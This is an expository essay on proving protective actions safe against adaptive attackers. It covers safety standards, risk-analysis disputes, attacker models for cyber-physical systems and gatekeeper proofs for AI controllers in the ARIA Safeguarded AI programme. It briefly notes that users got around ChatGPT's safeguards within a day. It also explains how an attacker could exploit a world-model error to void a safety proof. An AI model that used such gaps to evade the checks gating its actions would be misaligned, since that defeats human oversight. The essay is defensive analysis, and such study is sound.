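# Verifying Protective Actions Against Adaptive Human Attackers

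## Protective actions, safety proofs and the assumption that faults are random

Power grids, chemical plants and computer networks have defences that take protective actions, which are steps meant to keep a system out of a harmful state. For example, a relay disconnects a faulty line, or a server refuses a command. Engineers would like to prove that these actions keep the system safe before relying on them, and several industries have established methods for doing so. Engineers developed most of these methods for faults that occur by chance, such as a worn bearing or a lightning strike. A human attacker, however, can study the defence, look for the failure that does the most damage, and change plans when the defence changes. Control engineers, security researchers and game theorists work on proving protective actions safe against such adaptive attackers. AI safety researchers have also taken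 up the problem, partly because AI systems can now propose the actions and write the proofs, and partly because the same systems make attackers more capable.

In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, too much reactant flowing in can push the temperature to a dangerous level. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin, in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, describes an electronic protection system for such a reactor. When its sensors show that the temperature has climbed too far, the system takes two protective actions. It shuts off the inflow, and it opens vents so that the product can expand into a larger space and the pressure falls. These actions can also do harm, so designers who follow the international safety standard IEC 61508 have to consider whether a spurious activation would create a new hazard.

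Suppose now that an AI system runs the reactor and proposes to raise the inflow. A gatekeeper allows such an action only if it is shown to meet a safety specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, built a research programme around this idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In that design, AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the plant, then search for a proof that the AI controller is safe in that model. A separate, formally verified program checks the proof. Without a valid proof, the command does not reach the valve, so refusing it is also a protective action.

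### What a safety proof contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how such proofs would work. It uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the model. Without a world model, one can prove facts about the commands an AI issues, such as that they stay within some numerical range, but nothing about their effects, such as whether a reactor overheats.

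Suppose the specification is that a reactor's temperature never exceeds 200 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute while the inflow is open, and does not rise once the inflow is shut and the vents are open. The protection system reads the temperature every minute and, at 195 degrees or above, shuts the inflow and opens the vents. A reactor that starts below 195 degrees then never exceeds 198. If a reading is below 195, the temperature will still be below 198 at the next reading. If a reading is between 195 and 198, the protection system acts and the temperature cannot rise. The same argument applies after every reading.

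A certificate is a proof or bound that a small trusted program can check, no matter who or what found it. In the reactor, the certificate is little more than the number 198. The general version is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every harmful state, and no step that the world model allows may take it from zero or less to above zero. For the reactor, the function is the temperature minus 198. For a power grid under the control of a neural network, nobody could write the function by hand. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (the 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's founding thesis), therefore proposes using AI to search for the function and keeping the checker small. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker, so people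 can trust the result without understanding how the AI arrived at it.

The proof guarantees only what happens in the model. If the real reaction heats by 6 degrees a minute, or the inflow valve sticks, the reactor can pass 200 degrees even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much (human behaviour, for instance, can enter as a set of possibilities without probabilities). They also give a bound for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of error is at most ε in each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, the guarantee for a whole year is only about 59%. The bound also treats the model's errors as occurring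 at some rate, whereas an attacker may deliberately look for them.

Even so, the case for proofs is strongest where there are opponents. Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a defence to find its weaknesses, can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release and whose safeguards users got around within a day. They argue that there is always a risk that an adversary is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A proof that covers all inputs removes that risk, at least within the world model. One of their worked examples, an AI that translates computer code from one language to another, includes what an attacker can and cannot do in its world model. The framework can therefore account for attackers, but whether a given proof covers them depends on what its author included in the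 world model.

### How infrastructure standards describe trouble

In existing infrastructure, what the author puts there is usually a failure rate. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 as the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the reactor's shutdown. An engineer who follows it lists the hazards, estimates how bad and how frequent each one is, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. The protection has to reach one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Ladkin reproduces the targets in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*:

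| Level | Protection that acts rarely: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Protection that acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose experience suggests that the reactor overheats about once a year, and the shutdown system meets SIL 2, which means it fails on fewer than one in a hundred demands. The system would then fail to stop overheating less than once a century. Ladkin imagines an intruder who pushes the temperature up every day, which would shorten the reactor's life and invalidate the safety analysis. A system that fails once in a hundred demands would then fail three or four times a year, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

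Frequencies of this sort are reasonable for hardware. According to the standard's definitions, which Ladkin (2018) quotes in *Systematic and random error in systems*, equipment with many components fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". Bearings wear at much the same speed whether or not the maintenance schedule is published, so last year's records are a fair guide to next year. The IEC classes everything else as systematic failure, including design mistakes and all software faults, and concedes that nobody can accurately quantify those. Ladkin thinks this concession goes too far for software. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the process that delivers the input may well be random, and that process can be analysed statistically. This seems right, but the randomness then comes from the source of the inputs, and an attacker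 who has found the bad input can supply it at will.

These calculations also assume that failures are independent. If two backup valves each fail once in a hundred demands, and do so independently, both fail together once in ten thousand. Redundancy is attractive because it can make two mediocre valves as reliable as one excellent valve. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for an autonomous car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor.

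Safety engineers know that independence is harder to achieve than to assume. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, accepts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it shares no potential common cause of failure with the other layers. Where designers cannot rule out a common cause, they try to measure its effect, and the IEC standard includes an annex on how to do this for hardware. The usual method is to estimate the fraction of failures that affect both components at once. If 5% of the valve failures do so, the pair fails about six times in ten thousand demands, roughly six times as often as simple multiplication suggests. This correction is useful, but the 5% is itself a frequency drawn from experience with similar equipment, so the method handles shared dust or a shared maintenance error much better than it handles a person who has decided to disable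 both valves.

Grid operators instead use the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. If a city needs 200 megawatts and three lines of 100 megawatts each supply it, the city can lose any one line and still get the power it needs. The rule doesn't use probabilities, and it makes no difference whether lightning or a saboteur takes out the line. N-1 is therefore already a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who can disable only one component.

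Planning for only one loss at a time relies on failures being random. Suppose a region has 100 lines and transformers, each of which fails on average once in ten years, so the region loses a component about ten times a year. After each loss, the operators need half an hour to rearrange the power flows so that the next loss will be harmless again. If failures are independent, a second one falls within that half-hour about once in 175 years, and preparing for it may not be worth the money. Storms make failures somewhat less independent, so planners often count two circuits on the same tower as a single loss. The calculation doesn't apply at all to a coordinated attack, because the attacker chooses the interval between the two failures.

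The standards do address malice. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the hazard analysis has to include reasonably foreseeable "malevolent or unauthorised action", and if the analysts find a threat they should carry out a security analysis, for which the IEC points them to other standards. Ladkin complains that the edition requires no specific measure beyond these analyses and some documentation. The IEC's text for the third edition likewise sets no binding requirements on malevolent action apart from the hazard and risk analysis. (The software part of that edition reached the formal approval stage in June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a notice from DPS, the Albanian standards body.) Leaving security to other standards may be sensible for a reactor behind a fence, but it works less well for a defence whose whole purpose is to stop people.

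### Standing defences against deliberate attack

The most ambitious proposal for a defence of that kind is a civilizational shield, a standing protection against deliberate attack on a large scale. Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Somebody could design such machines to do harm, and Drexler thought that no fixed wall would hold against large-scale, organised malice. He proposed automated defences, which he called active shields, that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. He argued that enough redundant parts can make a system almost perfectly reliable, provided the parts do not share a design error. But a shield must also cope with everything that "intelligent forces can design and build", so he compared its development to running both sides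 of an arms race in a laboratory, with engineers and hobbyists pitting threats and shields against each other inside sealed containers.

Drexler later widened the term to any automated system that protects without threatening. One of his examples is a space-based defence that fires only at massive flights of missiles, so that its owner cannot use it to attack. Unlike a worn bearing, an opponent can learn the firing rule, work out how small a salvo the shield will ignore, and plan accordingly. Because a shield stands for years, opponents have plenty of time to study it.

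The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, has since extended the idea to biotechnology and robotics. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* warns that ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage, and that a world government strong enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. It proposes a shield with many owners. Sensors would collect encrypted data and reveal it only when it matched criteria that everyone had agreed in advance, and automated machines would then stop the offender. The parts of the shield would also watch one another, so that the rest could overpower any part that went rogue. Its rules would be open source, and all parties would test them before deploying the system together. Rival powers would be unlikely to accept the shield without this openness, but it also lets attackers study the design. The paper acknowledges other risks, including that some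 sensors may not be trustworthy, that a country may strike first if it expects a rival to deploy the shield alone, and that the shield may itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

Drexler's reasons for expecting a shield to succeed vary in strength. He argues that defenders can prepare their ground and that immune systems have held out against germs for a very long time. But germs, unlike human attackers, can't study a defense and plan around it. He relies more on the defender having a head start. If the leading power alone had automated engineering a million times faster than human engineers for a year, it could put a million years' worth of design work into the shield before anyone else could mount a serious attack. This argument requires that only a few groups have the powerful tools for a while.

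ARIA's programme made a milder bet of the same kind and later gave it up. In its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to build gatekeepers for cyber-physical systems (machinery under software control, such as an electricity grid). Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would lead to agreement that the most powerful AI should operate only behind such safeguards. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that the programme no longer needed to develop its own specialised AI. ARIA then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, also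 judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and made societal resilience the goal instead. Cyber-physical systems remain a longer-term ambition, but the 2026 funding call is for security-critical systems, and one of its two tracks is for adversarial evaluation.

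## Why failure probabilities mislead when the attacker can study the defence

The United States has tried applying failure rates to attackers on a national scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress urged the new Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist risks, and the national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. In its simplest form the method multiplies three numbers:

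Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack.

The formula works well for floods. Suppose a river reaches a certain height once in a hundred years, the levee fails one time in ten at that height, and a breach costs 500 million dollars. The expected loss is half a million dollars a year. River records supply the first number, soil mechanics the second and property data the third. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes as near the state of the art. For terrorism, however, it found multiplying the three numbers "not an adequate calculation tool", because a choice that changes one of them also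 changes the others. Unlike a higher levee, which doesn't affect where storms hit, a better-guarded port may well make an attack on the next port more likely.

### Estimates that the attacker can use

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the assessor currently knows, whether the risk is terrorism, a natural hazard or an engineered system. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, thought that treating terrorism like these other risks was the method's central mistake, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, act on their own information, which may include the defender's estimate.

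A defender's experts might rank five attacks from most to least likely, judging by how hard each one is to carry out. An attacker who knows the ranking might skip the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, skip the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carry out the third. The two attacks the experts thought most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker, with little idea of what would work, might trust the experts and attempt the attack they ranked first. That attack then happens, as it would have if the experts had ordered the list at random and put it first. Both attackers could be using the same ranking, so better technical judgement about the attacks would not tell the defender which attacker to expect.

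Secrecy would prevent this feedback, but the vulnerability figure would still depend on when the attacker chooses to strike. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who watches the target and attacks only on a day when the chance of success is at least *p*. If that chance varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, someone who attacks on a random day succeeds half the time. With *p* at 0.9, the attacker waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. With *p* at 0.99, the average wait is a hundred days and the success rate is 99.5%. An analyst therefore can't give a single probability that an attack succeeds without specifying how patient the attacker is.

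The reactor's shutdown system could have the same weakness. Suppose it fails on one demand in a hundred because technicians take it offline for three or four days a year. An intruder who makes one attempt a year at a random time gets through about once a century, but one who knows the maintenance schedule gets through every year. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already noted, among other faults, that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between its terms. Analysts can try to measure such correlations in engineered systems, but a patient attacker creates them on purpose.

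### What the attacker can find out first

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one attack and has two plans. Both sides know, without any leak of estimates, that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it between them, cutting the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and picks whichever plan is more likely to work.

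If the attacker has to choose on these odds alone, the conventional analysis is correct, and the defender should spend the whole budget defending against B. That saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation, while dividing the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out whether plan B will work, perhaps through a rehearsal or a bribed guard, but learns nothing more about plan A. There is a 60% chance that B will work, in which case the attacker uses it and succeeds. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker switches to A, which works 30% of the time. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives. Dividing the budget now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better choice has changed, even though the targets, the budget and the initial odds are the same.

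Research makes this difference only if it can change which plan the attacker chooses. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research, which might move the odds for B to 80% or 40% and the odds for A to 35% or 25%. B is then the better plan whatever the attacker learns, so the defender should again put everything into defending against B.

If the attacker can find out for certain about both plans, and chooses A when both would work, the probabilities of attack become 30% for A and 42% for B, with a 28% chance of no attack at all. Brown and Cox's figures then give these expected deaths:

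| Defender's budget | Attacker does no research | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Divided | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what research is possible can't tell which column applies. The probability of an attack by plan A could be 0, 0.4 or 0.3, and each value is consistent with everything the defender knows. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the row whose largest entry is smallest. That row is the divided budget, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 but results in 60,000 more expected deaths than the alternative if the attacker has done no research.

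Their own figures don't support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since only then might no attack come. An attacker who has researched both plans attacks only when they know the attack will work, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker does no research. With no defence at all, the research would raise expected deaths from 600,000 to 720,000. Their related advice may still be sound, because a defender who can convince attackers that no overlooked weakness exists may deter some of them, and conventional risk assessment doesn't account for deterrence.

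Probabilities can still be useful in this example. If the only uncertainty is whether the attacker can research B, the divided budget does better on average when the probability that they can exceeds 62.5%. A defender with a good basis for estimating that probability could use it. But the estimate has to be about what the attacker might learn, and the threat term in the formula doesn't require that.

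### When the records point to the wrong target

One might hope to avoid these judgements by counting past attacks. Brown and Cox's second example shows how that can go wrong. The defender has records of about 2,100 attacks of two types and can afford to strengthen the defences against one type. Attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so type A looks like the weak spot. The attackers know something that the defender does not, which is that some of the attacks were the work of elite teams and the rest of ordinary ones:

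| | Type A: successes / attempts | Type B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

For each kind of team, type B succeeds about twice as often as type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the pooled records only because the elite teams nearly always chose it, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens protection against type A and all the teams switch to type B, whose success rates stay the same, the overall share of successful attacks rises from 29% to 49%.

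The example's weak point is the 91% success rate, which comes from only eleven attacks. Elite teams that could succeed nine times in ten would presumably have used type B more often, unless good opportunities for it were rare. If they were rare, the teams that switched would do worse than 91%, and defending the wrong target would do less harm. The records can't resolve this because they only show how often attackers succeeded when they chose their own moment and method. Before spending the money, the defender needs to know what the same attackers would do if the defence changed.

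### Concentrating against chance, levelling against an attacker

When there are many sites to protect, the best way to divide the budget depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategic opponent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the allocation problem for both cases in *Nature plays with dice*. Against chance, the defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good. Against a strategic opponent, the defender should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing the money proportionally.

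*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) presents a version of the model simple enough to work by hand. An unprotected site *i* suffers damage *bᵢ* if it is hit, and each unit of protection there reduces that damage by *aᵢ* until no damage remains. If a natural hazard hits site *i* with probability *πᵢ*, each unit reduces the expected damage by *πᵢaᵢ*. The defender therefore fully protects the site where this product is largest, then the site where it is next largest, and so on until the money runs out, so at most one site is partly protected.

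An attacker goes wherever the remaining damage is greatest. The defender should therefore spend on the worst site until its remaining damage matches that of the second worst, then reduce both together until they match the third, and so on. If the money runs out when the worst remaining damage is *θ*, each site that started above *θ* has received (*bᵢ* − *θ*)/*aᵢ* units, and the others have received nothing.

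In a simple example, an operator has three electricity substations whose loss would cost 100, 80 and 40 million pounds. The operator also has 60 units of protection, each of which reduces the damage at the substation where it is placed by one million pounds. A storm will hit exactly one of the three, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% respectively. A saboteur could attack any one of them.

| Plan | Units at each substation | Expected damage from the storm (£ million) | Damage from the worst attack (£ million) |
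|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the storm | 0, 20, 40 | 38 | 100 |
| Best against the saboteur | 40, 20, 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Proportional to possible damage | 27, 22, 11 | 47 | 73 |

The best plan against storms spends nothing on the first substation, because storms seldom hit it. A saboteur who strikes there does as much damage as if the operator had spent nothing anywhere. The levelled plan raises expected storm damage by 12 million, but no attack on it can do more than 60 million in damage. That limit holds even if the saboteur reads the plan, although in the 2012 model the two sides choose at the same time. Spreading the spending this way still leaves the third substation with nothing.

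Golany and colleagues show that a defender with a single kind of resource can add to the levelled plan as the budget grows, without taking protection away from any site. With two kinds of resource this can fail, so a defence that has to stand for many years may need partial dismantling to remain the best plan. For layered defences, *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems*, which uses data on school shootings as an illustration, favours the outer layers when the risk is a matter of chance. Against a strategic attacker, it recommends dividing resources so that no layer is a more attractive target than another.

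### The dispute over probabilistic methods

Ezell and Collins (2011) answered Brown and Cox in a one-page *Letter to the Editor* in *Risk Analysis*. Brown and Cox (2011) quoted the letter's objections and replied to them in the same issue, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. The exchange was bad-tempered. Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had merely repackaged limitations the original article already acknowledged, and Brown and Cox responded that the letter didn't engage with any of their technical points.

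One objection was that toy examples don't prove that other methods would scale up to real terrorism risks. Brown and Cox answered that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Their examples do refute the claim that the formula is a reliable guide to spending, but they don't show that anyone can do better for a country with thousands of targets, which was Ezell's complaint. In response to that, Brown and Cox mostly list established techniques from operations research and declare that better risk analysis is easy.

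Ezell also called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and pointed to the elite and ordinary teams. This reply is good but incomplete, because analysts who can't condition on a secret can still consider what it might be. Brown and Cox did this themselves to get the 40% chance of attack A in their example. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender's probabilities can only reflect the defender's knowledge, and Brown and Cox show that such a probability is a poor basis for spending if nobody has worked out how the attacker will learn and respond.

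The sharpest disagreement was over whether experts can predict hostile decisions at all. Brown and Cox had cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting to argue that expert judgements of such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell cited a conflict-warning system developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox then quoted the system's evaluator, who had found that a naive model could come close to those figures largely by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses the start of every conflict, which is what a defender most wants to predict.

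A later experiment suggests that reasoning through the opponent's decision helps, though not by much. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in Spain in April 2019 to forecast three decisions, one of which was whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. The participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated how likely success was if the person acted, and how likely it would have to be for the person to act. The researchers combined these two estimates into a new forecast in four ways. Three beat the direct forecasts on average, but the fourth, which assumed that the person would certainly take the better option, did worse. Even with the better methods, about half of the forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. The participants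 were not intelligence analysts, who might do better, but none of the three people whose decisions they forecast had a reason to mislead them.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied both kinds of method to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging the attacker's choices directly is hard, particularly because the attacker adapts to what the defender does. Methods that model the attacker's decision break this judgement into smaller parts and show where the risk moves after each defensive measure. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents one such method, adversarial risk analysis, as a remedy for the faults of game theory, which assumes too much common knowledge, and of conventional risk analysis, which cannot represent strategic thinking.

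The National Research Council took a position between the two, somewhat closer to Brown and Cox's. It kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as a framework for thinking about risk and accepted that analysts could in principle estimate how each depends on the others. But it thought the feedbacks were too complicated to capture by simply multiplying the three together. The council found none of the department's risk methods adequate for making decisions, except those for natural disasters, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. Brown and Cox don't report such tests for their alternatives either, and large attacks are too rare to make testing easy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had already made a rough adjustment for some grants, cutting the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that less depended on guesses about attackers.

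### Why past operation cannot supply the chance of a model error

A safety proof can depend on the same kind of guess. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues needs a value for ε, the chance of a model error in each step. With ε = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 0.905. The errors need not be independent, but at every step, not just on average, the chance that the model is wrong, given that it has been right so far, must be no more than ε.

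If errors occur only by chance, operating records can support a value for ε. After 30,000 steps without an error, we can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 0.0001, provided that future steps resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which that condition fails without any malice. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that record may no longer apply if other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

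An attacker makes the condition fail deliberately. Suppose the reactor's world model is wrong about one unusual combination of inflow and coolant temperature, which occurs about once in a million minutes of normal running. The operator has three weeks of error-free records, about 30,000 minutes, and sets ε at 0.0001 per minute, a hundred times the true error rate in normal running. An intruder with a more accurate simulation of the reactor tries one random combination every second and can expect to find the bad one in less than two weeks. These trials leave no trace in the plant's records. The intruder then creates that combination in the real reactor, and the model is wrong at the next step. The true ε for that step is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A year of error-free records would have justified a smaller ε without making the attack any harder.

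The operator could try to include the chance that somebody finds such an error. If that chance is 5% over the 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls from 0.905 to about 0.86. But the 5% is the kind of threat estimate that Brown and Cox criticise. It depends on how many people are searching, what tools they have, and whether the published guarantee has attracted their attention. A red team provides better evidence than normal operation because its members are looking for errors, though an attacker may still be better at finding them.

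The operator can avoid such estimates by listing the attacker's possible moves in the world model without assigning them probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour in general. Under this approach, called nondeterminism, the proof must hold for every listed move. The operator can then reserve ε for parts of the model that an attacker can't influence, where past records are still good evidence. The guarantee now depends on the list being complete, because an attacker who finds a missing move is in the same position as the intruder with the simulation.

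## Stating what the attacker can do, see and know

The list of permitted moves is part of an attacker model, which states what an attacker can do, see and know. Security writers also call this a threat model. For the reactor, the modeller would first list the intruder's possible actions, such as changing the inflow or delaying a shutdown command. The modeller would then list what the intruder can observe, which may include the thermometer reading, and what they already know, which might include the trigger temperature, the maintenance schedule or a technician's password. A budget limits how many devices the intruder can tamper with, and how often. The modeller also has to decide whether the intruder plans before or after seeing the defence, and whether they can change the plan between temperature readings.

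A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the attacker has seen so far. If *A* is the set of all strategies that fit the attacker model, a worst-case guarantee takes this form:

*For every attacker strategy in the set A, the specification holds.*

The defence is fixed, so the attacker may study it before choosing the most damaging strategy. Proving that every strategy has some defence that stops it would be easier, but would only help a defender who knew which attack was coming.

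A proof that covers a large set of strategies also covers every subset, so enlarging *A* strengthens the claim, but it also rules out defences that were good enough before. In the reactor, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute and must not exceed 200. Suppose the protection system acts when a reading reaches *T* degrees, and the intruder can delay its commands by up to *d* minutes. The triggering reading is below *T* + 3, and the temperature can rise another 3*d* degrees before the inflow closes. The reactor is safe if *T* + 3 + 3*d* is at most 200, so *T* can be no higher than 197 − 3*d*. If normal running reaches 185 degrees, a trigger at or below 185 would repeatedly shut the plant down needlessly.

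| Longest delay the intruder can cause | Highest safe trigger | Compatible with normal running? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 degrees | Yes |
| 1 minute | 194 degrees | Yes |
| 3 minutes | 188 degrees | Yes |
| 4 minutes | 185 degrees | No |

The original trigger of 195 degrees is safe against an intruder who can only change the inflow, because the world model already lets the temperature rise at the full rate. The trigger fails if the intruder can also delay a command by a minute. If the intruder can cause a delay of four minutes, no trigger works, and the operator has to change the plant itself, perhaps by wiring the shutdown so that nobody on the network can delay it.

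If the defence doesn't rely on chance or on a secret, an attacker who sees everything can do no more damage than the luckiest blind attacker. The proof already has to cover every sequence of permitted actions, including those a blind attacker could only hit on by luck. Observations do matter when the defence relies on chance or on a secret. For example, if a guard checks one of ten doors each night, chosen at random, an intruder who picks a door blindly runs into the guard one night in ten, while an intruder who can watch the guard can always pick a different door.

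### People as sets of possible behaviours

A world model may have to include operators, customers and bystanders as well as attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They therefore prefer to model people nondeterministically, which means giving each person a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification for every combination of them. A single behaviour may still involve chance, as with an operator who misreads one dial in a thousand.

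Defining attackers by what they can do avoids having to guess their motives. If two reactor operators can each set the inflow to any value at any minute, a proof that covers every combination of their choices holds whether they act by mistake, out of boredom or to cause damage. It also holds if they collude, because any joint plan is one of those combinations.

The modeller still has to decide which moves to include in the attacker's set. Suppose one operator can also jam the vents by hand, and the reactor can't cool without them. Then the plant can't be proved safe. Locking the vents in a room that needs two keys would give a physical reason to leave the move out, but the model must then assume that the two key holders won't cooperate. The modeller could instead leave the move out because no sane operator would make it. But that relies on the kind of probability estimate that nondeterminism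 was supposed to avoid, and the estimate is harder to spot because nobody has written down a number. Including every physically possible move doesn't work either, because few plants could survive an operator with unlimited time and explosives.

### Limits on access

In the 1980s, cryptographers settled on a useful model called the Dolev–Yao attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. This attacker controls the whole network but cannot break the cryptography. They can read, drop, alter and reorder messages, and send new ones under anybody's name. *CPDY* (Rocchetto and Tippenhauer, 2016) sets out the standard rules for what the attacker can learn. Starting from messages they already know, attackers can join two together, split a joined pair, encrypt one with a key they hold, or decrypt one if they hold the right key. Their knowledge is everything they can learn by repeating these steps.

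An encrypted message is an opaque block to anyone without the key, but an attacker can still store it and send it again. If a pump accepts an encrypted "start" command that contains no date or counter, someone who recorded yesterday's command can start the pump today without decrypting anything. The model's rules are simple enough that software can search for such attacks automatically. The model also puts no limit on the attacker's patience or cleverness, so a security proof in it does not depend on how skilled real attackers are.

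Whether a verification tool finds an attack can depend on what access the model gives the attacker. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer modelled part of a real water treatment testbed, in which a tank fills through a motorised valve and the attacker wants it to overflow. In their first version, a controller reports the water level over the network to a central computer, which sends back the command to close the valve. The tool found that the attacker could cause an overflow by dropping the controller's messages. In the second version, the controller operates the valve and pump directly, without network messages, and the tool found no attack. That result was correct for the modelled attacker, who had no physical access, but the testbed also has a manual valve, and an intruder standing next to it might well cause a spill. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer then added rules for physical access, such as letting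 an attacker close a manual valve within reach, and the tool found physical attacks without needing a detailed model of the water's flow.

Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, specify what the attacker can do to each device. They assume that the attacker is already inside the system and study what can happen next. A class of attacks lists the time slots in which the attacker may read from or write to each sensor and each actuator (a device such as a valve or a cooler that acts on the plant). One class is weaker than another if the other allows everything it does. In an earlier version of the work, *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2016) also included a set of secured devices that no attacker could access. They didn't assume that every device could be secured, because battery-powered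 ones may lack the energy to encrypt all their traffic.

For each class, the 2019 version defines a top attacker, who may try any permitted action, with any value, in any permitted slot. If a system behaves no differently with the top attacker present, it tolerates every attack in that class and in all weaker classes. The top attacker doesn't need to read the sensors, because trying every possible value includes trying the right one.

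The example is an engine that warms by about one degree per time slot. When the thermometer shows more than 10 degrees, a controller switches on the cooling. Five slots in a row above 9.9 degrees are unsafe, and the engine stops if its temperature leaves the range from 0 to 50. Lanotte and colleagues first examined an attack that blocks the command to start cooling if the controller sends it in one chosen slot. The attack has no effect in the first eight slots, because the engine is still too cold to need cooling. In later slots it works about one time in ten, because that is how often the controller sends the command in the chosen slot. The controller never repeats its command, so a single blocked message lets the engine overheat until it stops. An attacker who could tamper in any slot would wait for the command and succeed every time.

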